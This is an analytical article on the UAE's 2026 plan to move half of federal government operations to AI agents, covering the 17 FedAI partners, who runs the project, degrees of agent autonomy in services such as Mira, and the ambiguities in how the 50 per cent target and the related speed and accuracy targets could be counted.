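# The UAE's 17 AI partners and its plan to move half of government operations to AI agents

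## The November 2026 announcement and the programme behind it

On Friday 27 November 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) named 17 technology companies as the first partners of FedAI, a shared platform on which federal ministries and authorities are to build and run AI agents. The companies include Microsoft, Google Cloud and the Abu Dhabi AI group G42. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Crown Prince of Dubai and a UAE deputy prime minister, attended the event and posted the news on X. The newspaper Al Bayan quoted his post at length in *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). He called the 17 a first group, which implies that more will follow, and said the aim was to move from testing AI applications to using them in everyday government work.

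An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps towards a goal. A chatbot can list the papers needed to renew a passport, whereas an agent could check the papers, fill in the form and submit it.

"Agentic AI" means the use of such agents. On 23 April 2026 the government announced the Agentic AI Project, which aims to move 50 per cent of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. FedAI (the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem) is the part of the project that supplies the technology. If the two years run from the April announcement, they end in April 2028, and seven months had passed by the time the government named its first partners.

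### Federal and emirate governments

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler and government departments. The constitution gives the federation a list of subjects, including foreign affairs, defence, nationality and immigration, and leaves everything else to the emirates. A federal authority issues passports, for example, while Dubai Municipality usually issues building permits in Dubai. The 50 per cent target and FedAI concern the federal level, so an agent that a federal ministry builds on FedAI would not handle those building permits.

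The federal government and Dubai's government are easy to confuse because the same people hold office in both. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid is prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai. His son, Sheikh Hamdan, is crown prince of Dubai and serves in the federal Cabinet as a deputy prime minister and minister of defence. The Dubai Media Office, the emirate's press office, also publishes English texts of federal Cabinet decisions.

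Dubai and Abu Dhabi also run their own AI programmes. The Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, in place since 2024, provides for a chief AI officer in each of the emirate's government bodies. Abu Dhabi has a joint initiative with OpenAI to speed up public services. In September 2026 its Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, as The National reported in *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

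### Who runs the project

Sheikh Hamdan attended the announcement of the partners and publicised it, but he does not run the programme. *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (The National, 2026) could suggest that he does. *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses launch of UAE Government AI partnership network* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) is more accurate, and "witnesses" matches the Arabic verb he used of himself in his post. As a deputy prime minister, he sits in the Cabinet that approved the project, but other people are responsible for running it.

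Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the whole project. His brother, the president Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, issued the directives behind it. On the day the prime minister announced the target, he gave Sheikh Mansour this role. He also chose Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, to lead a taskforce responsible for carrying out the project. Both appointments appear in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

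Sheikh Mansour does this work largely through a council of ministers that he chairs. On 28 April the prime minister renamed it from the Ministerial Development Council to the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and legislation that federal entities submit, makes recommendations to the Cabinet, and supervises the plans and projects that spread AI through federal operations. The Cabinet, headed by the prime minister, still gives the major approvals.

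Al Gergawi's group has had at least two names. In April it was called a taskforce. By 20 May, when Aletihad published *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), he was chairman of the "Agentic AI Project Executive Committee". In August a "National Committee for the Agentic AI Project", which may be the same group, organised a workshop for officials.

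Omar Al Olama is the person closest to FedAI. He has been the UAE's minister for artificial intelligence since 2017, and he leads the project's technology and data track under Al Gergawi. Al Bayan reports that this track launched FedAI. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which the government created in June and which reports directly to the Cabinet, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026). The authority absorbed the functions of his own AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the UAE Data Office. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority* lists keeping federal and local digital projects aligned among its duties. This makes the authority one of the few formal links between the federal project and the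 emirates' own programmes.

### The path before 2026

Officials present the project as the latest step in a 25-year series. Al Gergawi said the series began in 2001, when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launched an e-government initiative, and continued in 2013 with "smart government", which came with an order to provide services around the clock. Sheikh Mohammed was Crown Prince of Dubai in 2001 and became prime minister only in 2006, so this federal history starts with a Dubai project. In 2017 the UAE adopted a national AI strategy and appointed Al Olama as the world's first AI minister. The federal government also built some of the systems that agents will need, notably UAE Pass, which verifies people's identities online. Al Gergawi added that the UAE now leads the world in AI adoption, at above 70 per cent. He took that figure from a report by Microsoft, which became one of the 17 partners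 six months later.

### From the target to the platform

Most public information about April to November comes from official texts or from reports by the state news agency WAM that newspapers reprint. These sources are good evidence of who decided what and when, but much weaker evidence that anything works.

The April framework set the target and the deadline and provided for a phased rollout, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before agents were used more widely. In mid-May Sheikh Mansour's council reviewed the ministries' readiness, as Aletihad reported in *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting* (2026). On 18 May the Cabinet required each ministry and federal entity to form a team under its own minister or head, including the officials responsible for services, operations, digital transformation and AI. It also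 approved a first list of services to convert, in four categories (citizens, residents, businesses and the general public), and a training programme for all 80,000 federal employees.

According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the teams that carry out the change in each ministry also set targets and choose the indicators used to evaluate it. This is a sensible way to get indicators that fit a ministry's work, but it also gives a minister under pressure to show progress a say in what counts as progress.

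A retreat at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi, was reported two days after that Cabinet meeting. Al Gergawi presented the project there to more than 400 senior officials and divided it into five tracks. Aletihad listed the tracks and their leaders.

| Track | Leader | Field of work |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi, minister of state for government development and the future | Training federal employees to work with agents |
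| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama, minister of state for artificial intelligence | Procedures for adopting agents, approved systems, infrastructure for the models |
| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi, minister of state and secretary general of the Cabinet | Internal work: human resources, finance, procurement, internal audit |
| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, deputy minister of cabinet affairs for strategic affairs | Decision-making, and strategies that officials draw up and update with AI |
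| Government services | Mohammed bin Tuleiah, assistant minister of cabinet affairs | Services to the public |

Two of the five leaders hold posts in Al Gergawi's ministry, and a third runs the Cabinet's secretariat. None of the five heads a large service ministry such as health, education or interior. So the centre of government designs the programme and the ministries that deal with the public receive it, though their ministers answer for the result through the teams that the Cabinet ordered. The newsletter Middle East AI News also reports that a first group of four working agents was unveiled in May.

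Individual entities received their first deadline in June, at a workshop attended by more than 300 officials and specialists from 50 federal entities. Each entity had to pick at least one service or process to convert within 90 days. TAG 91.1, a Dubai radio station, reported in *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI* that officials would follow the work closely over the three months. These 90-day periods were the "sprints", a software development term for short, fixed periods of work that each end with something finished. At the start of July, Sheikh Mansour's council reviewed the project's timetable and stages, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026).

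The strategy track opened in August with a workshop for more than 100 officials. It extended the project beyond routine transactions to the preparation of policy. Its motto, from Al Hashimi, was "Human leads, AI enables", as quoted in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026).

The 90 days ended around the second week of September. On 9 September, Aletihad reported in *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) that Sheikh Mansour's council had reviewed the project's strategy and the plan to establish FedAI. The council also discussed the results of the first phase, which had focused on building skills, surveying services, operations and tasks, and setting priorities. Projects that the ministries had submitted were to start in the next phase. The report gives no count of services that agents had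 taken over. The sprints may have succeeded and the press text may have left out the number, but a government that publishes this many targets would probably have published that number too.

The government announced the 50 per cent target in April, before the survey of what federal entities do. Unless officials had an earlier, unpublished count, leaders chose the goal first and the ministries then looked for work to meet it.

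FedAI was already in use, at least in some form, six weeks before the Cabinet approved it. Sheikh Mansour wrote in a post on 13 October that his council had discussed the results of connecting ministries and federal entities to the platform, as well as a plan to launch AI assistants in stages (Emarat Al Youm, *منصور بن زايد*, 2026). This does not show that agents were handling real cases in October, since a ministry can connect to a platform without running anything on it.

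That decision came on 25 November, when the Cabinet approved a government strategy for agentic AI, with numerical targets for training, speed, quality and secure hosting, and endorsed the launch of FedAI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The same day it approved Mira, a personal assistant that is to become the only platform for federal government services, according to Aletihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026). The public will get Mira from March 2027. Residents will talk to Mira, while ministries will use FedAI to find suppliers and models and to build their own agents.

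Two days later the government named the 17 FedAI partners. On the same day it published a separate list of companies for the training programme. Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, reported partnerships with these nine firms, which will help to train federal employees.

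## What agentic AI means in this programme

The 17 companies are to help federal ministries build AI agents. An agent can do anything from looking up a rule to refusing a licence, so the programme's effect depends on how much the ministries let their agents do.

### How an agent handles a licence application

Suppose an accountant applies to a federal ministry for a licence to practise. The licence, invented for this example, requires a degree from a recognised university, three years of experience and no current suspension. She uploads a form, a scan of her degree certificate and a letter from her employer.

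The agent first reads the file, and the AI model inside it picks out her name, university and employment dates. An ordinary program that expects a date in a box can't use a letter that says she joined the firm "in spring 2023". The model can interpret that phrase, though it can also guess wrong.

The agent then has to find out whether anyone has suspended her. The model cannot open a register by itself, so it writes a short request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the record. The model reads the record and chooses the next step. An agent works by repeating this loop. If the register holds two people with the same name, for example, the model can search again by identity number.

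The agent then applies the rule. It may give the employment dates to a small program that counts the months, which is safer than letting the model do the sum. If she worked half-time for two of the three years, whether those years count in full is a matter of interpretation, and the agent needs either written guidance from the ministry or an official to ask.

Next it drafts a decision with reasons and a letter to the applicant. Finally, it either acts by asking the software to enter the licence in the register and email the accountant, or hands over by putting the draft and the evidence in an official's queue.

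The same model can either prepare licences or grant them, depending on its permissions. If the ministry's software rejects the agent's requests to change the register, the agent can prepare licences but not grant them. The agent's autonomy is therefore largely the ministry's choice when it sets up the system, whichever company supplied the model.

### Four degrees of autonomy

| Degree | What the agent does with the application | What the official does |
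|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Looks up the accountant's record and the rules that apply | Judges the case, writes the decision and enters it |
| Drafting | Also writes a proposed decision and letter | Corrects or rejects the draft, then enters the decision |
| Acting with prior approval | Prepares the decision and carries it out once an official agrees | Agrees or refuses before anything takes effect |
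| Acting with later review | Grants or refuses the licence at once | May check the case, or a sample of cases, afterwards |

For the accountant, the largest difference is between prior approval and later review. If the agent misreads her employer's letter, an official who has to approve the refusal has a chance to stop it. With later review, she receives the refusal first, and an official may never look at it unless she complains.

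One service can combine several degrees. The ministry could let the agent grant clear cases at once and send every proposed refusal to an official. Or it could use the agent only to look up records. In both cases, it could truthfully announce that its licensing service uses agentic AI.

### Chatbots and older automation

Chatbots and agents are less distinct than they used to be, because many chatbots now run several searches to answer one question. Such a chatbot is built much like an agent, but if all it produces is an answer, it is still just finding information.

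Older automation often acts with no person involved, but a programmer has fixed every step in advance. For example, a renewal program might extend a licence by a year if the fee has arrived and the register shows no suspension. It gives the same result every time for the same data and follows a rule an auditor can read, but it cannot interpret an employer's letter.

Many federal services were already digital before the Agentic AI Project began. Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 services in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. If a service already runs without an employee, adding an AI model may make it easier to use, but it does not remove any more human work.

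This matters for the industry ministry's figures. Sultan Al Jaber, the minister, said in November that the ministry had merged 15 services for industrial investors into one. Some transactions that took five days now take five minutes, and applicants fill in no boxes, down from 275. The ministry also saves about 14,600 staff hours a year, according to *الإمارات تطلق "ميرة"* (2026), published by the news site 24. That equals the work of about eight full-time employees at 1,800 hours a year each.

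Rasheed (2026), in *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI*, credited AI with the improvement, and so did Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*. But Al Jaber said the work began with redesigning the procedures and cutting requirements. A form can be cut to zero boxes only if the government gets the data elsewhere, usually from its own records, and a conventional program can fetch those. The figures may well be right, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from agents and how much simpler rules and shared data would have achieved anyway.

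### Al Gergawi's definition

In his speech to the May retreat at Qasr Al Watan, Al Gergawi, who leads the project, defined agentic AI as AI that goes well beyond retrieving information to carry out linked chains of tasks and manage operations independently and accurately. He compared it to "an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign", as quoted in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026).

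Accuracy is desirable in an agent but cannot be part of the definition, since an agent that makes mistakes is still an agent. The meaning of "independently" is less clear. An employee may work alone and then bring a draft to a manager to sign. If that counts as independent work, an agent that drafts decisions fits the definition. If "executes" means that the result takes effect, the agent has to act, with or without approval. A system that only finds information does not meet the definition on either reading.

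### The first four agents

The government launched its first four agents at the same retreat. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes each in one sentence. The table places them on the scale, along with the systems the government has described since.

| System | Published description | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing | Finding information or drafting fits best |
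| Tax audit agent | Improves data verification and tax reviews | Finding information, perhaps drafting |
| Customer service agent | Gives service staff fast access to information | Finding information |
| Technical support agent | Manages IT services and helps technical teams solve problems | Possibly acting, with unknown approval rules |
| GovAI assistants (about 140) | No description of their tasks | Unknown |
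| Cabinet AI Adviser (32 assistants) | Analyses policies, recommends, follows up on decisions | Finding information and drafting |
| Mira | Answers questions and carries out services for the public | Acting, with unknown approval rules |

The descriptions are broad. "Supports procurement teams" could describe an agent that compares bids, writes tender documents or sends orders to suppliers. The tax audit agent might compare a company's tax return with its customs declarations and flag a mismatch for an auditor, but its description doesn't suggest that it can send the company a bill.

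The technical support agent is the most likely of the four to act. It "manages" IT services, which could include resetting an employee's password without asking anyone. In that case it would be acting with later review, on a task where a mistake would do little harm.

The customer service agent, officially called the Customer Happiness AI Agent, is hard to classify as agentic. According to Dubai Media Office, it gives "service agents" rapid access to vital information so that they can respond faster. These service agents are employees, who take the questions and answer them using the information the system finds.

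By that description, it does not meet Al Gergawi's definition. A difficult question may require a chain of searches in several databases, which would satisfy the part about chains of tasks, but the result would still be information for a person to use. A better reason to doubt this conclusion is that the description is one sentence in a press release and may leave things out. If the system also opens a case, corrects an address or books an appointment, it is an agent by the minister's standard, and the government described it too modestly.

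Such a tool can be useful, because an employee who finds the right rule in ten seconds saves the caller a long wait. But the government chose it as one of its first four examples of agentic AI, so in practice it uses the term more broadly than the minister did in his speech. The launch announcement included no figures for cases handled, time saved or errors in any of the four systems.

### The GovAI assistants

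Al Gergawi said in the same speech that his ministry was running about 140 "Agentic AI assistants" on a platform called GovAI. The speech came six months before the Cabinet endorsed FedAI. He did not say what the assistants do.

The number is hard to interpret because people use the word "agent" for very small tools. Al Jaber, who also heads ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, told the retreat that ADNOC had more than 115 agents in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing. He said it also had 3,000 agentic models in active use, built by employees who had been trained to make them for their own jobs.

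The 140 GovAI assistants could resemble either group. A tool that one employee set up to summarise the morning's reports and a system that handles a whole department's invoices would each count as one assistant.

### The Cabinet AI Adviser

On 2 September the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Adviser, a set of 32 specialised assistants that analyse the policies, laws and programmes that come before ministers. They estimate each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. Dubai Media Office says the recommendations draw on an approved set of inputs and sources.

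This involves finding information and drafting, while ministers still make the decision. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the system will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. That could include minor actions, such as reminding a ministry of a deadline.

An AI system with little autonomy can still have a lot of influence. Suppose its sources leave out one group of firms, so it wrongly estimates that a new fee would cost small firms almost nothing. Ministers might approve the fee because of that estimate, even though no AI system made the decision. They may also have less time to notice the error, because the project's strategy track aims to make complex decisions ten times faster.

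At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a second system, for issuing Cabinet decisions. Agentic AI and the Adviser are to support it, "to ensure work continuity and a swift decision-making". The Cabinet did not explain what the AI would do. It may only format and circulate decisions that ministers have already taken, which is clerical work. But if it prepares decisions and issues them once ministers agree, it is acting with prior approval at the highest level of government, and what ministers see before they agree matters a great deal.

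### Mira

Mira is the clearest case of an agent in the programme. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid presented it on 23 November in a post that Al Bayan published in full. He wrote that Mira answers questions about government transactions, and also carries them out and coordinates with the bodies concerned. Some of his examples require Mira to act, such as renewing an investor's contract or a citizen's passport, while others only require information, such as telling a parent how a child is doing at school or answering a pensioner's question about a pension payment.

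The first services, due in March 2027, cover residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. All federal services are to follow by the end of 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*).

With Mira, two people could give prior approval. If the accountant asks it for a licence, Mira would collect her documents from government records, prepare the application and submit it. The accountant could approve the application before Mira submits it, and a ministry official could approve the licence before the ministry issues it. Mira could therefore do all of the accountant's paperwork while the ministry decides her case as it does today. The ministry could also have its own agent decide the case, and then no official would need to be involved. The government has not said which arrangement will apply to which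 service.

It has also said little about the accountant's own approval. According to Saseendran, Mira will process requirements "proactively". A reminder that her licence runs out next month would be proactive and harmless. But if Mira renewed the licence and charged her without asking, the accountant would have to undo a transaction she never requested.

The public has been able to try an early version. Ata (2026) reported on 8 December, in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services*, that the government opened a "Mira Lab" at GITEX Global, a technology fair in Dubai, with services from 27 federal entities. Visitors could test passport renewals, traffic fine payments, medical bookings, professional licensing for chartered accountants and permits to import protected animals.

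These services need different amounts of judgement. Processing a fine payment means charging the right person the right amount. A permit for a protected animal may depend on where the animal came from and whether its papers are genuine. It would make sense to let an agent complete the payment alone but still have an official approve the permit.

Trials at a fair can show whether people understand Mira and where they get stuck. They are much less likely to show whether the ministries' decisions behind it are correct, because a visitor who tests a service for ten minutes rarely learns whether the decision was right.

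The measures of success proposed by experts have a similar gap. Al-Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, told Al Bayan that Mira should be judged by the time it saves, the steps it removes and the share of transactions it completes at the first attempt. Saleh Al Hamouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, added the procedures abolished and users' trust and satisfaction. A high completion rate would be good evidence that Mira carries transactions through, but not that the outcomes are correct, because a permit that the ministry should have refused also counts as completed at the first attempt. Satisfaction ratings would probably miss the error too, since the applicant is unlikely to complain.

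### The change in official wording

On 23 April, Sheikh Mohammed announced that half of government would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", and said that AI models could now run a series of actions "without human intervention". Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI was no longer a tool and that it "analyses, decides, executes".

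According to Dubai Media Office, the same April statement also contained a weaker promise, that AI would be the government's "executive partner to support decisions". A system that supports decisions may only find information or write drafts, so the ambiguity existed from the first day.

Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* still used the phrase about autonomous decision-making on 12 May. Six days later, the Cabinet approved the first list of services and stated the target without the word "autonomous". *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* reports that the workshop on strategy and policy adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" in August.

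There is little evidence that the government backed away from autonomy over the summer. Two days after that Cabinet meeting, Al Olama, the minister for AI, was still describing systems capable of "independent thinking, planning, and execution". The August principle came from the policy track, one of the project's five, and few governments would want to say that AI leads on policy. In November, Sheikh Mohammed again stressed that Mira would carry out transactions.

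A more likely explanation is that officials describe different kinds of work in different terms. They promise that AI will advise the people who decide policy and will carry out routine services. One change may be real, though. In April the promise explicitly included decision-making by AI, while in November Sheikh Mohammed said that Mira would carry out transactions, without saying it would decide them.

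The technology's official Arabic name sounds more modest than the English one. Officials call it *al-dhaka' al-istina'i al-musa'id*, literally "assistant AI", and the name is part of Al Gergawi's title as chairman of the project's national committee, as Emarat Al Youm gave it in June. Arabic also has a word closer to "agent", *wakil*, for someone who acts on another person's behalf. Al Hamouri used a form of it when he spoke to Al Bayan about "agentic government".

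This probably explains why the English names vary so much. Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) covers the same four systems that Dubai Media Office calls agents. Most reports call Mira a "personal assistant", but TradeArabia's *UAE launches AI assistant 'Mira' for government services* (2026) calls it the "UAE Government Concierge Agent". Readers therefore cannot tell what a system may do from whether an English report calls it an "agent" or an "assistant". The Arabic name is not much help either, since Sheikh Mohammed used the Arabic for "personal assistant" in the same post in which he said that Mira carries out transactions.

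### What the government has promised

The clearest promise to the public is that by the end of 2027 a resident should be able to ask for any federal service in one place and leave the paperwork to Mira. The government could keep that promise with an official approving every passport and licence or with almost no officials involved, and people whose applications succeed might never notice the difference.

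What ministries have to deliver is much less clear. If a tool that finds information for call centre staff counts as agentic AI, a ministry could convert a service by giving its staff that tool and leaving every decision with the people who make it now. To meet the April wording, however, agents would need permission to change registers, issue documents and turn people down, in some cases before any official had seen the file.

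The November strategy leaves unclear which of these the government wants. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strategy provides for an Agent Control Tower, with continuous audits by AI systems and human reviewers. Auditors can review an agent whether it only writes drafts or refuses licences itself. The accountant would still need to know whether an official has to approve a refusal before it reaches her.

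## What 50 per cent of government operations could mean

Officials have restated the target many times since April, and their wordings differ on what to count, how far a service must change before it counts, and the date on which to count it. The government has to settle these points before anyone can check whether half of government has moved to AI agents.

### Half of what

The April and May wordings below come from Dubai Media Office and Aletihad, and the June and October wordings come from Emarat Al Youm. The August wording comes from *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, and the November wording comes from Gokulan.

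| Date and speaker | Half of what | Turned into what |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid | Sectors and services | Agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" |
| 23 April, later in the same text | Sectors, services and operations | "Autonomous Agentic AI models" |
| 18 May, the Cabinet | Services and operations ("at least" half) | Agentic AI systems and operation models |
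| 20 May, Al Gergawi | "Government work" | Work "powered by Agentic AI" |
| June, Al Gergawi | Operations, procedures and services | Models supported by agentic AI |
| August, report on the strategy workshop | Operations, services and tasks | Models driven by agentic AI |
| October, Al Olama | Services | Services that AI agents deliver |
| 27 November, Sheikh Hamdan | Sectors, services and processes | Transformed "through Agentic AI" |

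Some of the differences come from translation. The Arabic word *amaliyyat* can mean operations or processes, so Sheikh Hamdan's "processes" probably mean the same as the "operations" mentioned in April. Others are real. A service is something the public asks for, such as a passport, while an operation is usually internal, such as paying a supplier. A task can be as small as checking one invoice. Al Olama left out internal work, whereas Al Gergawi's "government work" could cover anything an employee does.

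"Sectors" is the vaguest of these words. If it means fields such as health and education, the government could reach 50 per cent by putting a single agent into each of half the fields. Officials also use the Arabic word to mean a large division of a ministry, and counting those would give a different total.

The meaning of the target also depends on whether services and operations are counted together. Suppose a ministry has ten public services and 40 internal operations. If it has to convert half of the combined total, it can choose 25 internal operations and leave every public service as it is. If it has to convert half of each, it must convert five services and 20 operations. Al Gergawi's plan for the project's tracks suggests the second reading, because it sets separate 50 per cent targets for institutional operations and government services.

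It is also uncertain whether every ministry has to reach 50 per cent. In the English text of the May decision, the teams in each entity are to transform at least half of "the federal services and operations", according to Dubai Media Office. That could be a total for the whole federal government, so a few entities with very large services could make up for the rest. A translation of the Arabic statement in innfiinityblog's *The Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the framework of roles* (2026) puts the target at half of the work "of the ministry/entity". This is weak evidence because the blog is anonymous and the translation is rough, but a target for each entity makes sense, since each minister leads a team for his or her own entity.

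### A ministry with ten services

The choice of unit can greatly change the result. A hypothetical ministry, for example, has ten services and handles a million transactions a year. One service, a simple renewal, accounts for 820,000 of them, and the other nine account for 20,000 each. An employee spends one minute on a renewal and 30 minutes on any other case.

| What the ministry converts | Share of services | Share of transactions | Share of staff hours |
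|---|---|---|---|
| Five small services | 50% | 10% | 48% |
| The one large service | 10% | 82% | 13% |

If the ministry counts services, it can meet the target by converting the five small ones, which leaves nine out of ten transactions unchanged. If it counts transactions, converting the renewal alone is more than enough, but this saves little work because employees spend hardly any time on it.

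The federal government had 1,633 digital services in 2025, so half would be about 817. The services handled 308 million transactions, an average of nearly 189,000 each, but a handful of popular services might account for most of that total. In that case, the government could move half of all transactions to AI agents by converting only a few services, or convert 817 less popular services and leave most transactions unchanged.

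Merging services makes counting harder still. The industry ministry merged 15 services into one. If a ministry with 30 services did that and ran the merged service with agents, it could claim to have converted 15 of its original 30 services, or 50 per cent. It could also count one of the 16 services on its new list, or 6 per cent. The second method would give the ministry little credit for the merger, even though it may be the most useful thing the ministry does all year.

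The government will most likely count services and operations, because ministries surveyed both in the first phase of the project and should have the lists. Counting staff hours would better measure the work that agents take over, but ministries would need to know how long employees spent on each service before the change.

### Converted to what degree

The wordings also differ on how much the agents must do. Dubai Protocol's website describes models that make decisions independently, and in September Al Bayan used an Arabic phrase that means "self-executing and self-directing". But Al Gergawi's June wording requires only that agentic AI support the models. If the invented ministry gave its renewal staff an agent that looks up records, agentic AI would support 82 per cent of its transactions, but employees would still make every decision.

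In August the project's national committee launched a guide for designing government services with agentic AI. According to Emarat Al Youm, it describes services that identify what a person needs and complete the request on that person's behalf. This description is the closest the programme has come to a standard for a converted service, and a search tool for call centre staff would not meet it. It doesn't specify whether "complete" means submitting an application or deciding it. It also fits internal operations such as payroll poorly, because they have no applicant.

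Mira could make the public half of the target very easy to reach. On 25 November, according to Al Bayan, Sheikh Mohammed ordered all federal entities to connect their services to it by the end of 2027, on timetables that the Cabinet approves. If connecting a service to Mira counts as converting it, the government will have converted 100 per cent of its services four months before the deadline, even if officials still process applications as they do now.

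Many services will also end up partly converted. An agent might finish 60 per cent of licence applications and pass the difficult 40 per cent to officials. This could work very well, but the service would count as fully converted if the government counted services, and as only 60 per cent converted if it counted transactions.

### By when

The two years end in April 2028 if counted from the first announcement. But on 14 October Emarat Al Youm reported Al Olama as saying that AI agents would deliver half of federal services "within the coming two years", which, taken literally, means October 2028. Sheikh Hamdan repeated "within two years" on 27 November, which would mean November 2028 if counted from that date.

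Officials don't announce an extension in any of these statements, and they are probably just repeating the original phrase. But seven extra months would lengthen a 24-month project by almost a third. Unless the government publishes an exact deadline, an official who wanted the extra time could quote the later statements.

### Twice as fast or ten times as fast

The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims to cut the time needed to complete government operations and develop strategies by at least 50 per cent, according to Gokulan. "Time" could mean how long an employee works or how long an applicant waits. Suppose a licence takes ten days to issue, but an official works on the file for only two hours and it sits in a queue for the rest. An agent that halves the official's work saves an hour, but the applicant still waits almost ten days unless the ministry uses that hour to shorten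 the queue.

In May Al Gergawi set a much harder target for the strategy track, which was to make complex decisions ten times as fast. That means cutting the time they take by 90 per cent, while the November target is a cut of at least 50 per cent. If a strategy now takes 100 days to prepare, the May target would reduce that to ten days and the November target to 50 or fewer. The government may still hold to both, since the November figure is a minimum and the two targets do not cover exactly the same work. If the Cabinet settled on 50 per cent because tenfold looked unrealistic, that was a sensible correction.

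A tenfold speedup is hard to reach because officials spend much of the time waiting for other people. If 40 of the 100 days go to consultation with companies and other ministries, the strategy would still take 40 days even if agents did everything else instantly. That is 2.5 times as fast. To finish in ten days, the government would also have to shorten the consultation, and it might miss an objection that would have improved the strategy.

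### What "90 per cent better" could mean

Gokulan reported that the November strategy also aims to make the government's work 90 per cent better and more accurate. Suppose officials now decide 92 of every 100 applications correctly. The 90 per cent target could then mean any of the following.

| Reading | Correct decisions per 100 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent more correct decisions | About 175 | No |
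| 90 percentage points higher | 182 | No |
| Accuracy reaches 90 per cent | 90 | Yes, but it would be a decline |
| 90 per cent fewer errors | 99.2 | Yes, though demanding |
| 90 per cent of outputs improve by some amount | Unknown | Yes, and perhaps easily |

The share of correct decisions can rise by 90 per cent only if it starts below about 53 per cent, and no government would want to say its passport and permit decisions were that inaccurate. The Cabinet put customer satisfaction with priority services at 92 per cent for 2025, Dubai Media Office reported. Satisfaction is a different measure from accuracy, but it also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it could rise from that level by at most about 9 per cent.

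"Quality" could also mean a score. On a five-point scale, a service that rises from 2 to 3.8 improves by 90 per cent, but one that already scores 4 can improve by 25 per cent at most, so the lowest-scoring services would have the best chance of meeting the target.

Al Gergawi's May target, a 100 per cent improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions, is even harder to interpret. If it means twice as many correct decisions, at most half can be correct now. If it means 100 per cent fewer errors, the target is no errors at all. Complex decisions are also hard to score because nobody has a list of the right answers. An auditor can check whether a passport went to someone who was entitled to it, but it may take years to find out whether a new fee was good policy, and people may never agree. The forecasts behind the decision are easier to score. If the finance ministry expected the fee to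 raise 50 million dirhams, officials can compare that with the amount it raised.

The most sensible way to read the November target is as a goal of making fewer errors. Each ministry would then have to measure its error rate before it starts using the agents, so that it has a baseline for comparison.

### 80,000 employees with the capacity of 800,000

According to Aletihad, Al Gergawi's training track aims to turn 80,000 federal employees into agentic AI experts with the productive capacity of 800,000. That would be a tenfold increase in output, though the programme aims to convert only half of the work.

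Amdahl's law shows why these numbers do not fit together. It is based on an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about the limits of speeding up computers, but it applies to any work in which only part gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose an employee spends 20 hours a week on renewals and 20 on inspections, and agents then take over all the renewals. She can spend 40 hours a week on inspections and do twice as many as before, while the agents handle twice as many renewals. However fast the agents become, she can't do more inspections than that.

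| Share of working time converted | Speed-up of that share | Total output | Equivalent workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | About 145,000 |
| 50% | No limit | 2 times | 160,000 |
| 75% | No limit | 4 times | 320,000 |
| 90% | No limit | 10 times | 800,000 |

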